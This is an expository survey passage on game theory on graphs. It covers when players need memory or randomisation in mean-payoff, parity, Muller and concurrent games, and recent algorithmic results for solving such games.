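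In the example, staying at a closes a cycle with average 1, while moving to b lets player 2 close a cycle with average 0. Player 1 should therefore stay, as she should when the discount factor λ is close to 1. More generally, any arena has finitely many positional strategies, so some pair of them is optimal for every λ close enough to 1, and that pair is also optimal for the mean payoff.

The argument with cycles also works for parity games. Player 1 wins the finite game if the largest priority on the closing cycle is even, ignoring the path that leads to the cycle. If she wins every cycle she deletes, the largest priority that recurs forever in the infinite game is also even. *Lasso Games* (2026) explains that if priorities on the path count too, the game is equivalent to a weak parity game, in which the largest priority seen at any time decides the winner. Weak parity games are much easier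 to solve.

Parity games also reduce to mean-payoff games. In an arena with n vertices, each edge of priority d gets the reward (−n)^d. A cycle that repeats no vertex has at most n edges, and one edge of priority d outweighs n − 1 edges of lower priority. The total reward on such a cycle is therefore positive exactly when its largest priority is even, and player 1 wins the parity game exactly when the mean-payoff game has a positive value.

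### Gimbert and Zielonka's test

In 2005 Gimbert and Zielonka characterised all the payoffs for which both players have optimal positional strategies on every finite arena. Their theorem lets one check two conditions on how player 1 ranks sequences of colours instead of writing a separate proof for each payoff.

For infinite sequences s and t, s ≼ t means that player 1 likes t at least as much as s. Let M, N and K be sets of finite sequences, with each set recognised by some finite automaton. [M] is the set of infinite sequences whose every finite prefix is also a prefix of a sequence in M. For sets X and Y of infinite sequences, X ≼ Y means that for every sequence in X, Y contains one at least as good, and X ≺ Y means that Y contains a sequence better than every sequence in X.

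The ranking is monotone if the past cannot reverse a preference between two sets of continuations:

if [xM] ≺ [xN] for some finite sequence x, then [yM] ≼ [yN] for every finite sequence y.

It is selective if a player gains nothing by switching between two kinds of loop:

[x(M ∪ N)\*K] ≼ [xM\*] ∪ [xN\*] ∪ [xK].

The star means any number of repetitions. M and N represent loops from a vertex back to itself, and K represents ways of leaving the vertex for good. The left-hand side contains everything the player can do by combining the loops in any order and perhaps leaving. The right-hand side contains only what she can do by using loops from M alone, using loops from N alone, or leaving at once.

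Gimbert and Zielonka proved that both players have optimal positional strategies on every finite arena if and only if player 1's ranking and player 2's opposite ranking are both monotone and selective.

The discounted sum passes. A beginning x of length k adds a fixed amount to the payoff and multiplies the rest by λ^k, so it never changes the order of two continuations, and the ranking is monotone. For selectivity, let V be the highest payoff available from combining the loops and perhaps leaving. If the best plan starts with a loop m of length k and discounted reward r, the remainder is worth at most V. Therefore V ≤ r + λ^k V, which rearranges to

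V ≤ r/(1 − λ^k).

The right-hand side is the payoff from repeating m forever, so player 1 can do as well by repeating one loop. If the best plan contains no complete loop, the right-hand side already includes it. Reversing the inequalities gives the same result for player 2.

Suppose that player 1 receives the mean payoff if the play satisfies a parity objective and minus infinity otherwise. She owns a single vertex with two loops, one with reward 1 and priority 1, the other with reward 0 and priority 2. Using only the loop with reward 1 gives minus infinity, because the largest recurring priority is odd. Using only the other loop gives an average of 0. But if she takes the loop with priority 2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the other loop the rest of the time, she satisfies the parity objective with an average of 1, so the ranking is not selective. With finite memory and no randomisation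 she cannot reach 1, because to satisfy the parity objective she would have to take the loop with reward 0 at least once every k steps, for some fixed k.

The earlier red-and-blue game violates monotonicity instead, because ending in blue is better than ending in red after a red start but worse after a blue start.

A payoff that fails the test can still allow positional play on a particular arena. Failure means only that some finite arena requires memory.

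### From one player to two

A corollary of the theorem is often easier to use than the theorem's conditions. If player 1 has optimal positional strategies on every finite arena where she makes all the choices, and player 2 has them on every finite arena where he does, then both players have them on every finite arena they share. As before, a single positional strategy must be optimal from every starting vertex, and the red-and-blue game has no such strategy.

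The corollary shortens the proof for mean payoff considerably. A player alone on a finite arena does best by going to the cycle with the best average she can reach and staying on it. If a cycle visits some vertex twice, it splits into shorter cycles, and one of these has an average at least as good, so she never needs a cycle that repeats a vertex. Each player therefore has an optimal positional strategy when playing alone, and by the corollary, each also has one when they play against each other.

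The corollary follows from the theorem because, whenever monotonicity or selectivity fails, a finite one-player arena shows the failure. In this arena, the sets M, N and K form paths through a single vertex, where the player needs memory.

Induction on the number of edges shows that monotonicity and selectivity give both players optimal positional strategies. If player 1 has several edges leaving a vertex w, splitting them into two groups gives two smaller arenas, each with only one of the groups. By induction, both players have optimal positional strategies in each arena. In the full arena, player 2 can remember which group player 1 last used at w and follow his strategy for the matching smaller arena. Each return to w then completes a loop from one of the two arenas, and by selectivity player 1 gains nothing from mixing them. By monotonicity, the better arena does not depend on how the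 token reached w, so she can permanently discard the other group of edges. Player 2's strategy here uses memory, but the same induction at his own vertices gives him a positional one.

Gimbert and Zielonka later proved a similar reduction for arenas with chance vertices, where a one-player game is a Markov decision process. The earlier positional results for Markov decision processes therefore extend to two-player turn-based stochastic games with discounted-sum, reachability, Büchi, parity and mean-payoff objectives.

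### When only one player needs to be positional

A designer who wants a simple controller may not care how much memory the environment uses, only whether player 1 has a positional winning strategy whenever she can win. Researchers often call objectives with this property half-positional, or simply positional.

When player 1 has a Rabin objective, she never needs memory, but her opponent may. A Rabin objective is a list of pairs of colour sets, and player 1 wins if, for at least one pair, colours from the first set occur only finitely often and colours from the second occur infinitely often. Player 2 has to defeat every pair at once, which can force him to keep returning to several different places. For example, if player 1 wins when red or blue occurs only finitely often, player 2 has to make both occur infinitely often.

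Testing player 1 alone is not enough to establish this one-sided property in general. Suppose player 2 chooses letters a or b, and player 1 chooses A or B. Player 1 wins if the play eventually repeats the same finite block forever, or if from some point on each of her letters matches the one just before it. On a finite arena where she makes all the choices, every positional strategy ends up on a cycle and wins. Now suppose the players alternate, starting with player 2, and each has only one vertex. Player 1 can win by copying player 2's letters, but this takes memory. If she always answers A, player 2 can choose b at his turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a at all others. She then loses because the play never settles into a repeating block and infinitely many of her answers fail to match.

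The corollary does not cover this objective because player 2 needs memory even when he plays alone. He has to avoid repeating himself.

This kind of failure cannot occur with ω-regular objectives. An objective is ω-regular if a finite automaton with a parity condition can read the colours one at a time and accept exactly the winning sequences. Every win-or-lose objective introduced so far except the copying one is ω-regular. In *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives*, Casares and Ohlmann (2025) recall their 2024 result that testing player 1 alone is enough for this class. Given a deterministic parity automaton for the objective, an algorithm can also decide in polynomial time whether player 1 ever needs memory.

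Closure under unions gives another way to recognise such objectives. Kopczyński conjectured that if player 1 can play positionally for each of two prefix-independent objectives, she can also do so when satisfying either one is enough. Casares and Ohlmann proved this for ω-regular objectives in 2024. Their result explains the red and blue example, since "red only finitely often" and "blue only finitely often" are both co-Büchi objectives. Kozachinskiy found a counterexample to the conjecture for finite arenas, but its objectives are not ω-regular.

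### Infinite arenas and universal graphs

A payoff can be positionally determined on finite arenas but not on infinite ones. Suppose a player owns a central vertex and, for every n = 1, 2, 3, …, can take a cycle of length n from it on which one edge has reward −1 and the others 0. She wants the limit superior of the running average to be at least 0. A positional strategy repeats one cycle forever, which gives an average of −1/n. But if she takes each cycle once, in order, the first N cycles give a total reward of −N in N(N + 1)/2 steps, so the average tends to 0. Casares and Ohlmann note that the opposite objective, keeping the limit superior below 0, never requires memory, even on infinite arenas.

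Ohlmann's 2023 characterisation applies to infinite arenas, unlike Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem, and treats one player at a time. It uses coloured graphs without players. A graph satisfies an objective if the colours along every infinite path form a winning sequence. A graph U is universal for an objective, up to a given size, if U satisfies the objective and every graph below that size that also satisfies it has a map into U that sends each edge to an edge of the same colour.

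The vertices of U must also be ordered so that every non-empty set of them has a smallest element. The graph must be monotone in this order, which means that if U has an edge from p to q, it also has an edge of the same colour from every vertex above p to every vertex below q. As stated in *Infinite Lexicographic Products of Positional Objectives* (Casares, Ohlmann and colleagues, 2026), the theorem is that Player 1 can play positionally for a prefix-independent objective on all arenas, finite or infinite, if and only if the objective has such a universal graph for every size.

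When the objective is that a bad colour occurs only finitely often, the vertices of U are ordinals, which extend the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … past infinity and have no infinite decreasing sequence. Good edges go from each ordinal to itself and to every smaller one, while bad edges go only to the smaller ones. A path with infinitely many bad edges would decrease infinitely often, so no such path exists and U satisfies the objective. Conversely, if every path in a graph has only finitely many bad edges, its vertices can be labelled with ordinals that never increase along any edge and decrease along each bad edge. This labelling maps the graph into U.

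U can be used to turn any winning strategy for player 1, however much memory it uses, into a positional one. The histories that can arise under the original strategy form a graph that satisfies the objective, so each history has a label in U. At each vertex v of the arena that player 1 controls, the new strategy always makes the move that the original strategy makes after the history with the smallest label among those ending at v. If this move leads to v′, the smallest label at v′ is no larger than the label of the extended history. Because U is monotone, it has an edge of the move's colour from the smallest label at v to the smallest label at v′. The same is true of every move player 2 can make. So every play under the new strategy corresponds to a path in U, and player 1 wins it.

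Casares and colleagues' version of the theorem allows arenas with uncoloured edges, which do not affect the winner. The neutral letter conjecture, which is still open, is that adding such edges never makes a positional objective require memory. Casares and colleagues built universal graphs for several objectives with infinitely many colours, including the objective that at least one colour occurs infinitely often. This had been one of the most promising candidate counterexamples to the conjecture, but it remains positional when uncoloured edges are present.

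### How much memory an ω-regular objective needs

Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that finite memory is enough for every ω-regular objective, but until recently nobody knew how to compute the number of memory states required. Casares and Ohlmann define the memory of an objective as the smallest k such that player 1 can win with k memory states on every arena where she can win at all, so a positional objective has memory 1.

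In their 2025 paper they showed that, given a deterministic parity automaton for an objective, computing the objective's memory is in NP. The memory required is the same over finite and infinite arenas. They also extended the result on unions: if two ω-regular objectives have memory k₁ and k₂, and at least one of them is prefix-independent, their union has memory at most k₁ · k₂. However, when k is greater than 1, testing player 1 alone no longer determines the memory she needs against an opponent.

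Their method arranges the states of an automaton into k chains. Any two states in a chain must be comparable at each even priority, meaning that a silent transition from one to the other, or a suitable transition back, can be added without changing which sequences the automaton accepts. A transition from a better state to a worse one is harmless because it only gives up an advantage. In the red-and-blue game, an automaton must distinguish "only red so far" from "only blue so far". Neither state is at least as good as the other for every continuation, so they cannot belong to the same chain. The player therefore needs two memory states, which matches the single bit used earlier.

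### Colours on vertices instead of edges

Whether the colours are on the edges or the vertices can change whether a player needs memory. Berthon and Le Roux (2026), in *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices*, use an objective with two colours, a and b, in which player 1 wins if the colours eventually alternate forever. If she owns a single vertex with a loop of each colour, she has to alternate between the loops, which requires memory. If there are instead two vertices, one coloured a and the other b, with every possible edge between them, including loops, she can win with the positional strategy of always moving to the other vertex.

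An arena with coloured vertices can be turned into one with coloured edges by giving each edge the colour of the vertex it leaves. The resulting arenas are a special case, because all the edges leaving a vertex have the same colour. Every objective that is positional with coloured edges is therefore also positional with coloured vertices, but the alternation objective shows that the converse is false.

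Colcombet and Niwiński proved in 2006 that, when edges are coloured, a prefix-independent objective is positionally determined on all arenas, finite and infinite, exactly when it is a parity objective under some assignment of priorities to colours. Mean payoff is consistent with this result because it is positionally determined only on finite arenas. In 2008 Kopczyński showed that testing one-player arenas is enough.

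Berthon and Le Roux proved the corresponding theorem for vertices coloured with finitely many colours. A prefix-independent objective is then positionally determined on all two-player arenas exactly when it is a parity objective on ordered pairs of consecutive colours. For the alternation objective, the pairs ab and ba have priority 0, and aa and bb have priority 1. The largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even exactly when the colours eventually alternate.

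One half of the theorem follows from the classical result. If we label each edge with the pair of colours at its ends, the game becomes an ordinary parity game with coloured edges, so both players have optimal positional strategies.

For the other half, it is enough to check a very small class of one-player arenas, called hub-cycle arenas. In these, every vertex can reach every other, and at most one vertex, the hub, offers a choice. The player therefore chooses a cycle each time the token reaches the hub. The arena with cycles of average −1/n is one example. If an objective is positionally determined on all vertex-coloured hub-cycle arenas, it is positionally determined on all vertex-coloured two-player arenas.

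Hub-cycle arenas show the effect of combining cycles. Suppose that several cycles start at vertices of the same colour, and that player 1 would win if any one of them repeated forever. Suppose also that they all pass through one hub, where player 2 chooses among them. A positional strategy for player 2 repeats a single cycle, so player 2 cannot win positionally. If the objective is positionally determined on hub-cycle arenas, player 2 cannot win with memory either, so player 1 wins every combination of these cycles. Berthon and Le Roux build the priorities from facts of this kind. They also show that the equivalence fails if there are infinitely many colours.

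When there are infinitely many priorities, it also matters whether they are on vertices or edges. Grädel and Walukiewicz studied games that player 1 wins if the smallest priority occurring infinitely often is even, and loses otherwise, including when no priority occurs infinitely often. They proved that both players can play positionally when the priorities are on vertices. Casares and colleagues point out that when the priorities are on edges, player 2 may need memory to run through larger and larger priorities.

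### Finding the strategies

Even when positional strategies suffice, trying them all takes exponential time. Checking a proposed pair of strategies is easy, since computing a best reply for mean payoff means finding the cycle with the best average.

A best reply to an optimal strategy is not necessarily optimal itself. Dorfman and Zwick illustrate this with a two-vertex game in which player 2 owns a and player 1 owns b. Suitable rewards are, for example, 0 for the loop at each vertex and −1 for each move between the vertices. Both vertices then have value 0. Staying at a is optimal for player 2, and moving from b to a is then a best reply for player 1. But if player 1 always moves from b to a, player 2 can always move back to b, which makes the average reward −1. Player 1's only optimal strategy is to stay at b.

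For the same reason, knowing the value of every vertex does not reveal the optimal moves in a mean-payoff game. With discounting, a player can play optimally by picking any edge that satisfies the one-step equation. In the two-vertex mean-payoff game, every edge leads to a vertex of value 0, so the values do not distinguish good moves from bad ones. Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies when the values are known is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game without them, even if an optimal strategy for the other player is also known. To read off optimal strategies for both players, one needs suitable values and a suitable second number for each vertex, called its bias or potential, which accounts for rewards on the way to the long-run average.

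Strategy iteration is a standard method that works well in practice. It starts with any positional strategy for one player, computes the opponent's best reply, switches to edges that improve the outcome, and repeats. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, helped to explain this success by showing that small random changes to the rewards make the expected running time of one variant polynomial on every arena.

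Guaranteed running times improved first for parity games. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave an algorithm that takes about n^(log d + 6) steps for n vertices and d priorities. This quasipolynomial bound grows faster than every polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Later algorithms rely on universal trees. The online survey *Parity games, the quasipolynomial era* explains that these trees are universal graphs for parity objectives. The algorithms search for a map into a small universal graph instead of searching through strategies. With n vertices, m edges and 2k priorities, their running time is proportional to m times the size of the smallest suitable tree, whose size grows roughly like n^(log k).

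These techniques brought no comparable improvement for mean payoff. In October 2026, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for deterministic and stochastic mean-payoff games, and for games that combine mean payoff with parity. An unreleased internal model produced the papers, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) groups as one family. According to *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026), these algorithms use the fact that, in the one-step equations, raising one vertex's value never lowers another's.

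Soleymani and Farina found a different algorithm at about the same time. It treats the one-step equations as a map f on lists of d numbers, one for each vertex, and looks for the list that f leaves unchanged. Applying f brings any two lists closer by a factor of at least 1 − γ, measured by their largest difference at any vertex. Simply repeating f takes a number of steps proportional to 1/γ, which can be exponential in the size of the game. Their algorithm finds the solution to within ε using at most

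(log(1/(γε)))^(C log² d)

operations and evaluations of f, where C is a constant. In stochastic games where log(1/(γε)) is polynomial in d, this is exp(O(log³ d)).

The algorithm keeps a box that contains the solution, and shrinks each side to 7/8 of its length in every round. For each vertex, it must either raise the lower limit or reduce the upper one without cutting off the solution. To choose, it first divides the vertices into two halves according to the lengths of their sides, and solves each half recursively with the other half fixed at the centre of the box. The results reliably show which limit to move only when the solution is extremely close to a face of the box. The algorithm therefore repeats this step for many shifted boxes and takes a weighted vote, a method known in machine learning as boosting.

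A polynomial-time algorithm followed in November 2026. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that it finds the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. Andersson and Miltersen had shown in 2009 that turn-based stochastic games with discounted, mean, parity and terminal payoffs are equivalent up to polynomial factors. Optimal positional strategies for all of these games, including the deterministic versions, can therefore be found in polynomial time. The problems that Dorfman and Zwick proved equivalent to solving a mean-payoff game can now be solved in polynomial time too.

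Games can be much harder to solve when the objective is positional for only one player. Deciding who wins a Rabin game is NP-complete, although player 1 needs no memory. Her opponent has the complementary Streett objective and may need a number of memory states that grows factorially with the number of pairs, k. Older constructions of his winning strategy enlarge the arena by a factor of k! and solve a parity game on the larger arena. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) reduces the computation by using a universal tree for the original n vertices instead of one for n · k! vertices.

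## Using a coin toss in place of memory

The memory requirements given so far for zero-sum games apply to players who never randomise. A player who may toss a coin can sometimes win with less memory, or with none.

Take the earlier game in which player 1 owns a vertex v with edges to a and b, both of which lead back to v, and wants to visit both infinitely often. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, uses such a game to show how randomness can make up for a lack of memory. As before, no positional strategy wins, but she can win by alternating or by tossing a fair coin at every visit to v. After k tosses, the chance that one side is still unseen is

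2 · (½)^k = 2^(1−k),

which is 1/2 after two tosses and about 0.002 after ten. The tosses are independent, so the same calculation applies from any later visit onwards, and the chance that either side ever stops appearing is 0.

The coin need not be fair. If she chooses a with probability p, the chance that she has not yet chosen both moves after k tosses is p^k + (1 − p)^k, which tends to 0 for every p strictly between 0 and 1. She therefore only has to give both moves positive probability, whereas in the quitting game each player had to quit with probability exactly 3/7 to keep the other indifferent.

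### Sure and almost-sure winning

A strategy is surely winning if every play that can arise under it satisfies the objective. It is almost-surely winning if the objective holds with probability 1 against every strategy of the opponent. Alternating between a and b is surely winning, but choosing between them by coin toss is only almost-surely winning, because the token could go to a every time, although this has probability 0.

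The difference does not affect whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, because payoffs are probabilities of winning and a player who wins with probability 1 cannot gain by deviating.

Suppose player 1 still owns v but now wins whatever happens, while player 2 needs infinitely many visits to a and player 3 needs infinitely many visits to b. Players 2 and 3 never move, and player 1 cannot improve on winning, so every strategy of player 1 gives an equilibrium. If she plays positionally, however, either player 2 or player 3 loses, so all three can win only if she uses memory or a coin. Alluwaym and colleagues note that equilibria in which particular players must win need memory in general. In this game she can toss a coin instead, and the resulting profile is an equilibrium from every vertex.

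This works even if player 1 is not indifferent between the two sides. If she too needed infinitely many visits to a, tossing the coin would still be a best reply, because she would win with probability 1.

### Muller objectives with an opponent

A Muller objective is upward closed if adding vertices to a winning set always gives another winning set. Visiting both a and b infinitely often is an example, as is any conjunction of Büchi objectives. In 2004 Chatterjee and colleagues proved that if a player with an upward-closed Muller objective can win a turn-based game almost surely, she can do so with a memoryless randomised strategy. Their result for Markov decision processes, which have no opponent, covers every Muller objective, but their result for games requires upward closure.

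*Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (Horn, 2009) explains why this works. Player 1 chooses uniformly among the moves that keep the token where she can still win almost surely. Let L be any losing set of vertices. If the opponent could keep the token in L forever, player 1 would lose, because every subset of L is also losing. So she can force the token out of L from every vertex. In an arena with n vertices and no chance moves, this takes at most n steps, and her random moves follow that route with probability at least n^(−n). The token is therefore outside L infinitely often with probability 1. This holds for every losing set, so the set of vertices the token visits infinitely often is almost surely winning.

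Other Muller objectives may still need some memory. Horn's main example has four colours, a, b, c and d. Player 1 wins if a and b both recur and d does not recur without c, so the winning sets are {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}. The objective is not upward closed, because adding d to {a, b} gives a losing set.

The Zielonka tree of an objective shows how much memory it needs. The tree starts from the set of all colours and lists under each set its largest subsets with the opposite outcome:

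- abcd wins
  - bcd loses
  - acd loses
  - abd loses
    - ab wins
      - a loses
      - b loses

For pure strategies, a set with no children counts as 1. A losing set takes the largest number among its children, and a winning set takes their sum. This gives 2 for ab, 2 for abd and 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for the whole tree. Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz proved in 1997 that the whole tree's number is exactly the number of memory states that player 1 needs on the worst arena. Horn proved that with randomisation, all the childless sets directly under a winning set count together as 1. Then a and b together contribute 1, and bcd and acd together contribute 1, so two memory states are enough, and some arena requires both.

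Horn's strategy has two memory states, one for tossing and one for steering. While tossing, player 1 picks uniformly among her moves and switches to steering with probability ½ at each step. While steering, she heads for c wherever she can force a visit to it. Elsewhere she moves into a region without d and randomises her moves there, so that a and b recur. She returns to tossing whenever the token visits c. If she eventually steers forever, a and b recur and d does not. If she keeps switching, c recurs and the tossing makes a and b recur with probability 1, so it doesn't matter whether d recurs.

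A player who can randomise needs no memory on any arena exactly when every set in the tree that wins for her has at most one child or only childless children. Horn also showed that, for every Muller objective, randomisation saves memory for at most one of the two players. Every subset of a childless set, including the empty set, has the same outcome, so all childless sets in a tree have the same winner, and only the other player can benefit from counting them together.

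### Combining parity with averages

In *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives*, Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin (2012) studied objectives that also involve rewards, asking when a memoryless mixed strategy can win almost surely if a pure finite-memory strategy wins surely. An energy objective requires that an initial credit plus the running total of rewards never fall below 0.

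| Objective | Player alone | Against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One mean payoff together with parity | Yes | Yes, to within any ε > 0 of the required average |
| Several mean payoffs, with or without parity | Yes | Not always |
| Several energy objectives, or energy together with parity | Not always | Not always |

For example, suppose that player 1 can take a loop at v for a reward of 1, or make a detour to a vertex t and back, with a reward of −1 on each of its two edges. She wants to visit t infinitely often and to average at least 3/5. If she takes the loop eight times before each detour, she collects 8 − 2 = 6 every ten steps, which is just enough. Instead of counting, she can make the detour with probability 1/9 at every visit to v. She then takes the loop eight times between detours on average, and her long-run average is again 3/5 with probability 1. If she makes the detour with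 probability γ, the average is

(1 − 3γ)/(1 + γ).

This approaches 1 as γ shrinks, but with γ = 0 she never visits t. A finite-memory strategy cannot achieve an average of exactly 1 either.

The proof for games with an opponent combines two positional strategies in a similar way. The first maintains player 1's average payoff, and the second forces a visit to the required vertices within n steps. At each step, she follows the second strategy with a small probability and the first otherwise. With probability 1, she follows the second for n consecutive steps infinitely often. For any ε > 0, her average falls by less than ε if she follows the second strategy with a small enough probability.

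With several mean payoffs and no opponent, a randomised memoryless strategy can achieve the same long-run averages as a pure finite-memory strategy. The finite-memory strategy eventually repeats a finite cycle. At each vertex on the cycle, the memoryless strategy picks each outgoing edge with probability equal to the proportion of visits to that vertex that are followed by that edge in the cycle.

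An opponent can make those frequencies unpredictable. Suppose the players take turns adding either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) to a pair of totals. Each player's turn takes two steps, and player 1 needs both averages to be at least 0. She can achieve this with memory by answering each of the opponent's choices with the opposite one. Without memory, she can only choose (1, −1) with some fixed probability p. If p is at least ½, the opponent always chooses (1, −1) too, and the expected averages are p/2 and −p/2. If p is below ½, he always chooses (−1, 1). In both cases, one expected average is −¼ or lower.

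Adding an opponent to a game between one player and chance can also make memory unavoidable. For some prefix-independent objectives, known constructions turn memoryless strategies for Markov decision processes into strategies for two-player stochastic games, but the new strategies use exponentially many memory states. Dantam and Mayr proved in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* that exponentially many states are necessary in general, even for randomised strategies.

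### When a coin cannot help

Under an energy objective, a losing play fails after finitely many steps, when the total falls below 0. If a randomised strategy allows such a play, its losing beginning has positive probability against some opponent. For energy alone, an almost-surely winning strategy therefore also wins surely, and player 1 can replace each toss with any move the toss could select. Chatterjee and colleagues use this argument in their 2012 paper to show that randomisation saves no memory for energy objectives. Randour gives an example in which the player must take a loop N times before each detour. This requires N + 1 memory states, although they only need to form a simple counter. If the player instead tosses a coin that gives the right number of loops on average, she sometimes takes the detour too early.

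A fair coin also fails with probability 1 if a and b must alternate strictly. Each toss after the first must differ from the one before, so the chance that k tosses alternate is 2^(1−k), which tends to 0. Requiring alternation only from some point on doesn't help, because consecutive tosses match infinitely often with probability 1. Deadlines cause a similar problem. If both sides must appear in every ten consecutive visits to v, the coin eventually gives ten identical results in a row and the player loses.

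In the red-and-blue game, order does not matter, but the player chooses only once, so no later toss can make up for a bad choice.

### Where the randomness enters

A player with finite memory can randomise any of three steps: picking the first memory state, choosing the moves and updating the memory. Randomising the moves is the most common option in games on graphs. Randomising only the first state amounts to drawing one pure strategy at the start and following it forever.

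In the games considered here, if players remember everything they have seen and done, drawing a pure strategy at the start can produce the same probabilities over plays as randomising at every move, by Kuhn's theorem. Main and Randour (2022) showed in *Different strokes in randomised strategies* that this equivalence fails for finite memory, even with a single vertex and two moves, a and b.

| Random steps | Possible behaviour | Impossible behaviour |
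|---|---|---|
| First state only | Choose once between "always a" and "always b" | Toss a fair coin at every turn |
| Moves only | Toss a fair coin at every turn | Always have some chance of playing a, yet possibly never play it |
| First state and moves | Always have some chance of playing a, yet possibly never play it | Begin a similar pattern afresh after every a |
| Updates only | Begin a similar pattern afresh after every a | Randomise the very first move |
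| Updates, and also the first state or the moves | Everything that is possible when all three are random | |

If only the first state is random, the player chooses from finitely many pure strategies, each of which produces a single play. At least one play therefore has positive probability, whereas every play has probability 0 if the player tosses a coin forever.

If the player randomises only her moves and a always has a positive chance, that chance is at least the smallest positive chance of a in any of the finitely many memory states, so she eventually plays a with probability 1. If her first memory state is also random, she can start with probability ½ in a state that always plays b, and otherwise in one that tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b. After k moves, all b, the chance that the next is a is 1/(2(2^k + 1)). This chance is never 0, but it shrinks so fast that with probability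 ½ she never plays a. Without random memory updates, however, the set of memory states she might be in can never grow during play, so she cannot keep restarting this pattern forever.

When a player must visit both a and b infinitely often, choosing her initial memory state at random does not reduce the memory she needs, because every strategy she might draw has to win by itself. Randomising only the memory updates does not help either. With one memory state and no random moves she plays positionally, so she needs at least two states, as many as for alternation. Only random moves let her win with a single state. A random choice made once at the start is useful for a different purpose, when an equilibrium has to give the players prescribed payoffs.

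Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, compared how much memory different kinds of randomisation save for Muller objectives in general. Choosing a pure strategy at random at the start never reduces the number of memory states needed in the worst case. Random moves reduce it for some objectives, including Horn's four-colour example, where it falls from four to at most three. Horn's two-state strategy also uses random memory updates, and Cristau and colleagues left open whether random moves alone can always match his bound.

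## Games in which players move at the same time

In turn-based games, a player can randomise to use less memory. When two players move at the same time, randomising also hides a player's next move from the other, which a deterministic strategy cannot do however much memory it uses.

In matching pennies, two players at a single vertex each choose heads or tails at the same moment. If the choices match, the token moves to a vertex where player 1 wins, and otherwise to one where she loses. If she always makes the same choice, player 2 can win by making the other. If she chooses heads with probability p, player 2 can hold her winning probability to the smaller of p and 1 − p. Her best choice is p = ½, which wins with probability ½ whatever player 2 does. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so the value is ½, and in the only equilibrium both players toss a fair coin. Memory cannot help, because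 the history contains only the starting vertex when the players choose.

As in rock-paper-scissors, remembering earlier rounds does not help a player who never randomises. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a game in which player 1 throws a snowball at one of two windows while player 2 stands behind one of them, and they play another round after each miss. If player 1 uses a pure strategy, player 2 can stand behind the other window every time. If player 1 tosses a fair coin before each throw, she misses k times in a row with probability 2^(−k), so she eventually hits him with probability 1.

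### Hide or run

*Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) traces another snowball game, hide or run, to Kumar and Shiau (1981). Player 1 is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home, and player 2 has a single snowball. They choose their moves at the same time in each round.

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hides | Another round | Player 1 gets home |
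| Player 1 runs | Player 1 gets home | Player 1 loses |

If she hides while he throws, he has no snowball left and she can walk home.

Suppose she runs with probability p in every round. If player 2 never throws, she eventually runs with probability 1 and gets home. If he does throw, the snowball hits her only if she runs in that same round, which has probability p. She therefore wins with probability at least 1 − p against every strategy. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, calculate her exact winning probability when player 2 throws with probability x in every round:

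1 − xp/(p + x(1 − p)).

For p = 0.1, her probability of winning is 0.9 if he throws at once and about 0.95 if x = 0.1. She can guarantee a probability as close to 1 as she likes by making p small enough, so the value of the game is 1.

However, no strategy guarantees player 1 a win with probability 1. If she never runs, player 2 can wait forever and she never gets home. Otherwise, there is a first round in which she runs with positive probability q. Player 2 can wait until that round to throw, so she loses with probability q. This argument applies to every strategy, however much memory it uses.

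The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 1 wins with probability w under some profile. If w is less than 1, she can gain by running in every round with a fixed positive probability smaller than 1 − w. If w equals 1, player 2 can gain, either by waiting forever or by throwing in the first round in which player 1 might run. The game does have an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. If player 1 runs with probability ε in every round, she wins with probability between 1 − ε and 1 whatever player 2 does, so neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

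De Alfaro and colleagues call a target limit-surely reachable if a player can reach it with probability as close to 1 as she likes. In hide or run, player 1 has to accept long delays to do this. If player 2 always waits, player 1 takes 1/p rounds on average to get home, which grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Player 2 can also choose a single strategy that prevents every strategy of player 1 from winning with probability 1, but only if he uses memory. If he throws with the same positive probability in every round, she wins with probability 1 by hiding until he throws and then running. If he never throws, she wins by running at once. But suppose he throws with probability ¼ in the first round and halves the probability in each later round. These probabilities add up to ½, so he has at least an even chance of never throwing, and hiding forever does not win with probability 1. Running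 in any round is also risky, because he might throw in that round. De Alfaro and colleagues show that strategies of this kind need infinite memory in general.

### Games that pay only at the end

Hide or run is a recursive game, a type of game with terminal payoffs that Everett introduced in 1957. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Recursive game*, every finite two-player zero-sum recursive game has a value, and for any ε > 0 each player has a memoryless strategy that is optimal to within ε.

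In a finite concurrent reachability game, the player who wants to avoid the target always has an exactly optimal memoryless strategy. The player who wants to reach it may have an optimal strategy from some vertices and not from others. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) proves that, for every ε > 0, this player has a single memoryless strategy that is optimal wherever an optimal strategy exists and within ε of optimal everywhere else. Kiefer and colleagues later gave a simpler proof that a single memoryless strategy is optimal wherever an optimal strategy exists, and their proof also applies when this player has infinitely many moves.

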